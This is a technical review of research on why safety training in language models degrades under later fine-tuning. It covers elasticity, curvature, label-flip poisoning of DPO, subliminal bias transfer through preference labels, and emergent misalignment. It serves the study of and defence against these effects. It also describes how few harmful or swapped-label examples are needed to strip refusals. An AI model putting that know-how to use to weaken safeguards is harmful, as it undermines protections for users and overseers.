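A model that has learned a behaviour well gives the opposite behaviour a very low probability, and supervised fine-tuning makes its strongest updates on improbable targets. This explains how a few conflicting examples can undo the behaviour on the prompts they contain, but not why it also weakens on other prompts or why harmless data can weaken it. Theories attribute these wider effects to the weights that different prompts share, the size of the pretraining data, the curvature of the loss, or the similarity between old and new data.

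### A refusal that lasts six steps

Suppose a model refuses a particular request with probability $p = 0.99$ and answers it with probability 0.01. The SFT loss is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, if a developer trains it to answer, but only 0.01 if the developer trains it to refuse. The log-odds of refusing, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, start at 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ has size $p$, or 0.99, when the target is an answer and $1-p$, or 0.01, when it is a refusal.

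With a step size of 1, each step of training on the answer subtracts the current refusal probability $p$ from its log-odds $z$. The probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70, 0.54 and then 0.40, dropping below one half at the sixth step. The first step lowers the log-odds the most but lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, while the fifth lowers it by 16. A refusal rate can therefore seem to collapse suddenly even though the log-odds have been falling since the first step.

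Restoring refusal takes much longer than removing it. By the same rule, the model would need about 100 steps of training on refusals to raise its refusal probability from 0.40 back to 0.99, because the gradient shrinks as refusal becomes likely again. Starting from a higher refusal probability also helps little. A model that began at 0.9999 would fall below one half after ten steps instead of six.

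The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour the model produces with high confidence, including bad behaviour, and to single training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses gradients to choose which examples to train on.

### Shared weights

The example leaves out the fact that one set of weights produces the replies to every prompt. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for how one training step on a prompt $x$ with target $y$ changes the model's predictions on another prompt $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, gives it for a single token as

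$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push from the training example, which was 0.99 in the first step above. $\mathcal{K}$, the kernel, measures how far a change in the weights that alters the model's raw scores on $x$ also alters them on $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in those scores into changes in log-probability.

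To see the kernel's effect, suppose the example includes a second prompt, which the model also initially refuses with probability 0.99 but never trains on. If the second prompt receives half of every push, its refusal probability falls to 0.89 over the six steps. If it receives a tenth, the probability falls only to 0.98, and if the kernel is zero, it stays at 0.99. If the kernel is negative, training on the first prompt strengthens refusal of the second.

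Two prompts can have a large kernel even if they seem unrelated to a human reader, because the kernel depends on the model's gradients rather than on topic. The kernel also seems fairly stable during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports this for a small image-recognition task, and *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but largely keeps its direction. Measuring the kernel at the start of training may therefore help predict which learned behaviours will weaken.

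Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, built a general theory on this formula. They divide possible responses into aligned and non-aligned ones, and let $S$ be the total probability of the aligned ones. In the simplest case, with one token and no sharing between tokens, a training step changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-)\cdot q \;-\; S\sum_i (\tilde\pi^+_i)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i(\tilde\pi^-_i)^2\Big].$$

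Here $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the model's distributions within the aligned and non-aligned tokens, and $q$ is the distribution of the training targets. The first term, the "driving force", is positive when the targets resemble the model's aligned responses and negative when they resemble its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the "rebound force", which depends only on the model's current state. When $S$ is high, the rebound force usually lowers it.

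The sum of squares is large when the model has only one way of being aligned. It is 1 if the model always refuses with the same opening token and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. At $S = 0.99$, the rebound force is about ten times weaker in the second case. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using four sets of safety data that ranged from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster under later training, on both unsafe responses and ordinary instructions. The forces are too complex to measure in a large model, so the result supports the theory only indirectly.

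The two forces cancel when the training targets follow the model's own distribution. This fits the milder effect Fraser and colleagues found when they trained a model on its own answers.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of tuned behaviour to the size of the pretraining data. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its earlier state with far less data than the alignment training used.

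Their theory treats training as data compression. A good predictor can store a text in few bits, because a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the code. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible responses, which branches at every token, and assume that a larger model can learn the tree to a greater depth. A model trained on several datasets learns their average, weighted by size:

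$$p^{\mathcal D} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|\,p^{\mathcal D_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|}.$$

The compression rate $\gamma^{\mathcal D_i}$ is the length of the code for dataset $\mathcal D_i$ divided by the original length. Ji and colleagues compare datasets using a normalized rate, $\log M - \gamma^{\mathcal D_i}$, where $M$ is the number of endpoints in the tree. Because $\gamma^{\mathcal D_i}$ is subtracted, a larger normalized rate means better compression, although they describe a smaller one as better.

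The theorem concerns a large pretraining set $\mathcal D_1$, a small alignment set $\mathcal D_2$ and an even smaller set of new data $\mathcal D_3$, the perturbation. Let $k = |\mathcal D_1|/|\mathcal D_2|$, which is much larger than 1, and $l = |\mathcal D_3|/|\mathcal D_2|$, which is much smaller than 1. As the perturbation grows, the normalized rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the pretraining and alignment sets satisfy

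$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation degrades the fit to the alignment set about $k$ times faster than the fit to the pretraining set. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the model should lose its alignment about 1,000 times faster than its pretraining.

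"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the effect of further training to a pull on two springs joined end to end. A force $F$ acts equally on both springs, so $F = k_1\,\Delta l_1 = k_2\,\Delta l_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the stiffnesses and $\Delta l_1$ and $\Delta l_2$ the extensions. The stiffer spring stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and extension to the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The analogy illustrates the inverse relation between size and change, but a stretched spring contracts by itself when the pull stops, whereas a model's weights don't change until it is trained again.

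### The assumptions behind the elasticity theorem

The proof assumes that the probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their theory, but the factor $k$ does not depend on it. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the weights of one possible response in the three datasets, scaled so that each has an average of 1. The initial change in the model's fit to dataset $j$ is

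$$A_j = \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{x_j x_3}{k x_1 + x_2}\right] - \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Multiplying $A_1$ by $k$ and adding $A_2$ gives $\mathbb E[x_3] - 1$, which is zero. So $A_2 = -kA_1$ for any distribution.

The minus sign contradicts the theorem, in which both rates move in the same direction. The published proof drops $x_2$ from the denominator when calculating the change for the pretraining set, and the resulting error is as large as the answer. When the three datasets are independent, as the theorem assumes, the correct calculation gives a slightly worse fit to the pretraining set and a better fit to the alignment set. Unrelated new text reduces the weight of the pretraining set, which had been crowding out the alignment data.

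The independence assumption is therefore a more serious problem than the Pareto distribution, because it excludes new data that contradict the alignment set. Dropping it restores much of the intended conclusion. If the new data give no weight to the responses in the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set falls by $1/(k+1)$ per unit of $l$, while the fit to the pretraining set rises by $1/k$ of that amount. The model then moves towards its pretraining distribution, but only because the new data conflict with the tuning. The repaired theorem gives no reason to expect harmless, unrelated data to weaken the tuning.

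The theory's remaining difficulty is that it models sequential training as training on all the data at once. With $k = 1{,}000$, the alignment data make up 1/1,001 of the mixture. Adding a contradictory set as large as the alignment set would reduce that share to 1/1,002 and lower the probability of the aligned responses by about 0.1%. Yet in experiments by Peng and colleagues, ten harmful examples removed most of Llama-2's refusals.

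The mixture also describes the starting point poorly. If a certain request is always answered in the pretraining text and always refused in the alignment data, a model of the mixture would refuse it about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas real tuned models refuse reliably. The mismatch is smaller for requests that are rare in pretraining text, but it arises mainly because recent training affects the model more than its share of the data would predict. Elasticity may still be a good name for what happens in experiments, including those in which Ji and colleagues saw tuned models revert quickly, but the theorem does not explain the size or speed of the effect.

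### Curvature and the fourth-power law

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain how harmless training can damage safety. They first give a reason to expect no damage. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a space of a billion weights, a random update has on average only a millionth of its squared length in those directions. Updates for an unrelated task should therefore nearly always miss them.

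They measure the loss of an aligned behaviour as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses, and assume that the starting model already gives these responses exactly the right probabilities. The loss then equals the KL divergence from the starting model on the relevant prompts. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, it is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

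where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly movement in each direction changes the model's output. Sharply curved directions are those in which a small movement changes it a great deal. The theory needs three conditions, which together form what Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few directions account for almost all of the curvature. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the curvatures in descending order, the first $d$ are at least $\lambda$ and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
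- The gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss is at first nearly at right angles to those directions. In symbols, $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, so that $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

An example with two directions shows the mechanism. Let $a$ be movement in a direction that improves mathematics performance and $s$ movement in a direction that refusals depend on. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-a - c\,a\,s$, with $c$ positive, and the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. At the start, $a$ and $s$ are both zero, and the fine-tuning gradient has no component along $s$. Once $a$ has grown, increasing $s$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to move $s$. After a short time $t$, $a$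 is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. The safety loss is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

In general, the movement in the sensitive directions grows with $t^2$, and the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so the predicted loss is at least about

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac18\,\gamma^2 t^4 .$$

If the gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the beginning, movement along them grows in proportion to $t$ and the loss in proportion to $t^2$. The fourth-power law therefore predicts less damage early in training than direct overlap does. It explains why damage is small at first and then rises rapidly.

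Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their proof doesn't fully support that claim. Their lower bound on the loss contains an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. The $t^4$ law holds in the two-direction example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic, but the general proof doesn't establish it for early training. Any initial overlap adds a term that must become negligible before the law applies, and by then the approximation may no longer hold. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the proof also requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant related to the speed of rotation.

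The assumption of a perfect starting model also matters, because a model whose safety tuning was incomplete can become safer with further training, as Qwen-4B generally did in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

The paper's experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with nonzero curvature, so some concentration was certain, but the sharp decline among the leading directions is informative. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions.

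When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, sets of bad medical and financial advice had high overlap scores, as did an openly harmful set, while ordinary summaries and mathematics had low ones. With LoRA, there was no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness. Two harmless datasets slightly lowered Llama's harmfulness score under LoRA, from 1.11 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The overlap score uses the finished weight changes, so it supports the idea of sensitive directions but doesn't test whether curvature bent the training path towards them. They did not measure the growth of the loss over time, or $\gamma$, which would require too much computation.

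### The trade-off between safety and capability

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, ask how well a developer can do when trying to preserve safety. Their theory describes the best solution to a training problem rather than the path that training takes. It covers two strategies.

In one, the developer adds safety examples to the task data and gives their loss a weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the curvature above). Since the original safety data are often unavailable, the added examples are a substitute. Chen and colleagues bound the safety gap, the excess loss on the original safety data, by a term proportional to $1/\lambda$ plus terms that grow with the differences between the substitute and original data. A heavier weight and a closer substitute therefore give a better guarantee. The excess loss on the new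 task satisfies

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both sets}} \hat{\mathcal D}(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$ is the share of the safety data with prompt $x$, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the target distributions of responses in the safety and task data. Only prompts that occur in both sets count, and only if their targets differ. For example, if 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, the divergence on each is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the bound is $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 0.05$. If the sets share no prompts, the bound is zero.

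The proof of that last result relies on a strong assumption, that the model gives the task's answers on task prompts and the safety answers everywhere else, without interference between them. It therefore omits shared weights, as the log-odds example did. The bound on safety also requires the log-probabilities to stay within a fixed range, so it gives little reassurance about a model that assigns almost no probability to some safe responses.

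The other strategy keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned model $\theta_s$ and needs no safety data. The safety gap $G_s$ then satisfies

$$G_s(\theta) \le L_s\,\epsilon + G_s(\theta_s),$$

where $L_s$ is the steepest rate at which the loss on the safety data can change with distance in that neighbourhood. The cost thus depends on the local landscape. If it is flat, the developer can allow a large movement, and if it is steep, even a small one may be costly. Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the remaining loss on the new task, which improves with the size of the task gradient. Their proof of it works only if $\epsilon$ leaves room for a sufficiently large gradient step. A model that may not move at all learns nothing.

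The experiments testing the theory used Llama-2-7B, first aligned on Orca, a set of general instructions with GPT-4's answers. Alpaca instructions with GPT-4's answers were a better substitute for Orca than the same instructions with an older model's answers. Training on code interfered less with the Orca objective than training on general instructions did. Restricting the weights preserved the aligned behaviour well but limited what the model learned. The experiments measured "safety" as the loss on Orca, so they are evidence about keeping general instruction-tuned behaviour, not about refusals.

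### Predictions that could tell the accounts apart

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides explanations of safety loss into those based on the model, such as elasticity, and those based on the data, such as similarity. The kernel belongs to both groups because the model determines which data count as similar. The accounts also differ in which quantities they include.

| Account | Data size | Model size | Similarity | Training time |
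|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with shared weights | Each conflicting example adds a push; pretraining size has no direct effect | No direct prediction | Decisive, but measured in gradients | Steady fall in log-odds at first; refusal rate falls slowly, then quickly |
| Elasticity | The ratio of pretraining to alignment data sets the relative loss | Absent from the theorem's ratio | Excluded by the independence assumption | None; only the amount of data counts |
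| Curvature | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Depends on overlap with sensitive directions, not topic | Fourth power without initial overlap, second power with it |
| Trade-off theory | No direct prediction | Enters only through the assumption that the model can represent all the answers | Shared prompts with different answers raise the cost; a close substitute for the safety data lowers it | None; it describes the finished solution |

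Researchers could test elasticity by varying the amount of pretraining while matching the models' size and initial probability of refusing, then training them all on the same conflicting examples. Elasticity predicts that models with more pretraining will lose the tuned behaviour faster, whereas the log-odds account predicts no difference unless the kernels differ. Ji and colleagues found faster reversal in later checkpoints of one small model, but later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than the number of tokens they were trained on.

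Another test would compare two equally confident habits, one that matches the pretraining text and one that contradicts it. Under elasticity, the matching habit should last longer. In the log-odds example, both should disappear at the same speed. Showing that a model can revert quickly doesn't distinguish the two theories, because both predict it.

Elasticity alone also does not easily explain why the effects of earlier training persist. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models' safety scores were about equal, and then trained them on the safe responses again. Models with more of the original safety training relearned faster. They attribute this to differences that remain within the groups of aligned and non-aligned responses even when each group's total probability is the same across models.

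Evidence on model size is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues found stronger reversion in larger models, although their theorem doesn't predict it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. The effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in the largest. Larger models are often pretrained on more data and may learn the new examples faster, so a fair comparison would need to control for both.

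The similarity between task data and safety data could help distinguish the trade-off theory from theories that include shared weights. Under the trade-off theory, a model can learn a task without becoming less safe if the task data share no prompts with the safety data. But Springer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, and Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Qwen's result suggests interference through shared weights, and the difference between the models suggests that the topic of the data is a poor predictor of how much interference occurs. Measuring the kernel between mathematics and safety prompts before training would show whether it predicts the difference.

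The fourth-power law makes the most specific prediction about training time. When plotted against training time on log-log axes, the KL divergence on safety prompts should rise with a slope of 4 if curvature causes the damage and 2 if the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. The harmful-compliance rate can't distinguish these cases, because a steady fall in log-odds also makes it rise slowly at first and then suddenly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models trained on insecure code were still aligned at step 8 but misaligned by step 40, which fits both accounts for the same reason.

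Changes in the learning rate can also be misleading. Many training runs begin with a warm-up in which the step size rises steadily from zero. During the warm-up, the distance travelled grows with the square of the number of steps, and the KL divergence with the fourth power, even when the path is straight. Researchers would need to plot the divergence against the sum of the step sizes rather than the number of steps.

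The kernel's direction is stable, so a safety prompt that shares nothing with the training examples at the start should remain nearly unaffected. This is some evidence against a large role for curvature, but small changes in direction could still matter if the sensitive directions curve sharply enough. None of these accounts currently predicts the rise and later fall in harmfulness that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found.

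## Experiments that train on rejected or opposite responses

Training a tuned model on the opposite of what it has learned directly tests how durable the learned behaviour is. SFT on a few hundred to two thousand opposite examples can undo much of the earlier training. Swapping the labels in preference training has had effects ranging from a clear reversal to almost no change. Preference training can even weaken refusals when every label favours refusing.

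### Training back towards an earlier checkpoint

Ji and colleagues, who proposed that tuned models are elastic, tested whether a model is easier to train backwards than forwards, an effect they call resistance. They fine-tuned a base model for one epoch on data split into three equal parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and had each checkpoint answer held-out prompts. Forward training fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and backward training did the reverse. They compared the training losses for every pair of checkpoints, using three Llama models and three datasets: Alpaca, the safety set BeaverTails, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

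The backward loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons. For the first two checkpoints of Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the backward loss was 0.159 and the forward loss was 0.202. The gap was largest for Llama3-8B on Alpaca (0.227 backward, 0.323 forward) and smallest for Llama2-7B on TruthfulQA (0.1719 backward, 0.1721 forward). Another random seed could easily reverse the smallest gap, but chance is unlikely to explain 27 results in the same direction, even though the comparisons share models and data.

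A lower loss does not necessarily mean that a model is easier to move, however. When a model $\pi_2$ starts to train on text sampled from another model $\pi_1$, its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1}[-\log \pi_2(y)] = H(\pi_1) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_1)$ measures how unpredictable the text is to the model that wrote it, so it doesn't depend on the model being trained. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, the backward loss will be lower even when training is equally easy in both directions. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own text would remove this problem. All the checkpoints also came from the same fine-tuning run, so the backward training never used the base model as its target. The experiment shows a consistent asymmetry within instruction tuning, which is weaker evidence of a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

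### Positive examples followed by negative ones

Ji and colleagues use "rebound" to mean a fast return to earlier behaviour after opposite training. To test for it, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from IMDb, and a classifier measured the share of favourable reviews that the trained model wrote. In the other, the examples were safe and unsafe replies from BeaverTails, and a scoring model rated the safety of the trained model's replies.

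Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster when they were trained on negative examples. Ji and colleagues report that these models ended up worse than models with less positive training. Most of the fall came after a small number of negative examples, and the scores then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the early fall as a return to the pretraining distribution and the levelling off as resistance to leaving it.

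One model's score could fall faster than another's only because it started higher. If two models start at 90 and 70 and both score 20 after training on the same negative examples, the first has lost more points per example because it started 20 points higher.

A higher starting point doesn't explain why the better models ended up worse. In the log-odds example from the previous section, a model that starts ahead stays ahead. Refusal probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 fall to 0.40 and 0.23 after six steps of the same training. If the curves really cross, something else must differ between the models.

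One possible explanation is a spring-like pull towards pretraining, but the result fits poorly with Ji and colleagues' analogy, in which a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring. Ten times as much positive data should then make the positive behaviour harder to shift, not easier. Another possible explanation is practice, since a model trained on 10,000 favourable film reviews has also learned how film reviews are written and may need fewer unfavourable ones to learn to write those.

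Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, training on negative examples first and positive ones second, and again the model reverted quickly. The effect therefore doesn't depend on negative reviews being easier to learn. But practice with reviews would help in either order, so this control can't distinguish the effect of practice from an elastic pull back towards earlier behaviour. A more informative control would first train a model on the same number of mixed reviews. If that model then reached the same low score after the same negative examples, practice would be enough to explain why the scores cross.

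### Larger models and longer pretraining

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A Qwen1.5 model with 72 billion parameters also showed the rebound on film reviews. To vary the amount of pretraining, Ji and colleagues used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Scores fell faster for later checkpoints. On film reviews, the same trend appeared among earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens.

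These results are consistent with a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour that strengthens with more pretraining, but a simpler explanation is that larger and better-trained models learn any new data faster. Ji and colleagues note that the larger Qwen models responded more strongly to both positive and negative data, which favours the simpler explanation. A fairer measure would divide how fast a model loses the positive behaviour by how fast it learned it.

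Ji and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with DPO instead of SFT as the reversal step, marking the negative review as chosen and the positive one as rejected. The models still rebounded, and the effect again grew with model size and pretraining. However, the DPO gradient shows that swapping the labels affects a model differently from training on opposite SFT targets.

### What swapping the labels does in DPO

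For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, let

$$D = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

be the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Moving the weights in the direction of $D$ makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Let $m = \beta\,[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)]$ be the scaled margin, where $g_\theta$ is the gain in log-probability over the reference model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, so the gradient of the loss is

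$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,D.$$

Swapping the labels changes the sign of the margin. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, with gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}} = +\beta\,\sigma(m)\,D.$$

Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the two gradients differ by exactly $\beta D$.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this result to defend against an attacker who swaps selected labels. The paper studies log-linear models, in which $D$ is fixed for each pair, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage each swapped label could do, and remove the riskiest pairs or give them less weight. In a neural network, the difference is still $\beta D$ at every step, but $D$ changes with the network's weights, so its value is not known in advance.

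When training begins, $m$ is zero, so $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ are both one half. Swapping a pair therefore reverses the initial gradient without changing its size. The weight on this gradient doesn't depend on how confident the tuned model is, because the loss measures only changes from the reference. If refusing and answering are the only two possible responses, the difference between their log-probabilities is the log-odds of refusing. The gradient with respect to the log-odds then has size $\beta/2$ at the start, whether the model refuses half the time or almost always.

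In SFT, by contrast, the size of the update depends heavily on the model's confidence. In the log-odds example, the gradient on the log-odds was 99 times as large for a target that contradicted the model's refusals as for one that agreed with them. In DPO, the two gradients are the same size at the start of training.

Training on swapped pairs slows down as it lowers $m$, and any correctly labelled pairs in the data gain influence. When $m$ reaches $-2$, a swapped pair has a weight of only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for a correctly labelled pair.

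The same formulas predict what happens when only some labels are wrong. If a random share $f$ of otherwise similar pairs has swapped labels, the average initial push is $1-2f$ times that of clean data, or 60% when a fifth of the labels are wrong and 20% when two fifths are. The opposing pushes balance when $\sigma(m) = 1-f$, which gives a final margin of about 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Random errors in fewer than half of the labels should therefore weaken the learned preference without reversing it, unless the model memorises individual pairs.

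### Partly flipped labels

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Llama3-3B on three preference sets, with labels swapped at random with a probability of 20% or 40%. On average, the models picked the preferred response in 72.6% of test pairs without added swaps, 67.8% with 20% swaps and 62.8% with 40%. All three figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, so the models still learned to favour the preferred responses.

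DPO models also changed little when 20% of labels were flipped. Their win rate against reference answers fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win. The damage was clearer at 40%. Zhang and colleagues compared standard DPO with their own method, in which two models train side by side and each selects reliable pairs for the other. On the dialogue test MT-Bench, their method won 45% of comparisons and lost 26% when they added no flips. With 40% of labels flipped, it won 61% and lost 9%.

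Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF were unreliable before any were flipped. Flipping labels may do less damage when a dataset already contains many errors. This could explain why the reward model trained on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully filtered set, lost the most accuracy, falling from 83.9% to 60.6% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

Other work suggests that models are more sensitive to flipped labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%. They also argue that real errors are not random, because people are more likely to mislabel long, difficult or closely matched responses. Their method estimates the chance of an error for each pair and adjusts that pair's weight in DPO. The weight is zero when that chance is 50%,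 which agrees with the factor $1-2f$.

### Training one model in both directions

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on its bias through preference labels alone. They used both SFT and DPO to train the same model on the same pairs, either with the original labels or with every label swapped, which should reverse what the model learns.

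The model in training, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the log-probability of each continuation under the judge, then marked the one with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained the model on these pairs, which had no visible connection to animals, and tested it with multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows the shift in preference for the judge's animal, compared with a model trained on pairs from a neutral judge.

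| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | +0.90 | +1.98 | +1.04 |
| SFT on rejected responses | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| DPO with original labels | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
| DPO with swapped labels | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |

Every shift had the expected sign, but SFT on rejected responses had very little effect. The model had written those responses itself, so they were on-policy data and already fairly probable, which left SFT little to change. SFT also didn't use the preferred responses they had lost to. DPO used the contrast between the two responses in each pair and produced shifts between 3 and 25 times as large. Geng and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained models on answers with different numbers of section headings.

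The DPO and SFT runs are not fully comparable, because the DPO runs used up to 30,000 examples and the SFT runs up to 10,000. A second round of training, on new responses from the trained models, strengthened the effect of SFT on rejected responses for all three animals but weakened the effect of swapped DPO for two of them. The results had no clear direction when the judge chose between two continuations, as judge models usually do. An arbitrary preference for an animal is also much less entrenched than a habit such as refusal, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence of how easily a model would lose its safety training.

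In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used swapped labels on behaviour closer to instruction tuning. They trained three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca with SFT, then trained four versions of each with DPO, using original and swapped labels for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The swapped labels were meant to produce an unhelpful model and a model that preferred harmful responses. Subtracting the weights of a swapped model from those of its correctly labelled counterpart gave a "preference vector", which they could add to the SFT model to strengthen the desired behaviour.

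According to the derivation above, the first steps of the original and swapped runs are exact opposites, but the overall weight changes were only partly opposed. Liang and colleagues found cosine similarities between them of −0.47 to −0.71, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If the two changes are equally long, they share a component that accounts for 14% to 27% of their squared length. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least, random variation can't explain this component, because runs with the same labels and different seeds had a similarity of about 0.998. Part of the change therefore came from training on these pairs, regardless of which response was labelled better. This part may include the fall in the probability of both responses that often occurs in DPO.

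Liang and colleagues give no separate scores for the swapped models, so the amount of damage is uncertain, but their other results offer indirect evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score was 1.27 when they added only the weight changes from the correctly labelled runs, and 3.25 when they also subtracted the changes from the swapped runs. The swapped runs had evidently moved the weights in a harmful direction, although some of the improvement may have come from the size of the combined change, which was about 1.8 times as long as the correctly labelled change alone. Because the starting models had received little training in refusal, the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn an opposite preference than that it will lose an established one.

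*On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (Yi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that reversed preference training barely changed one 7B model's refusals.

### When correct labels reduce refusals

DPO can also weaken refusals when all the labels are correct. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied how chosen responses become less probable during DPO, which they call likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that become more probable instead are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse or mean the opposite.

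In the first experiments, each training run used a single prompt that asked for a one-word reaction to a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Harmful shifts, such as the one from "No" to "Yes", tended to occur when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

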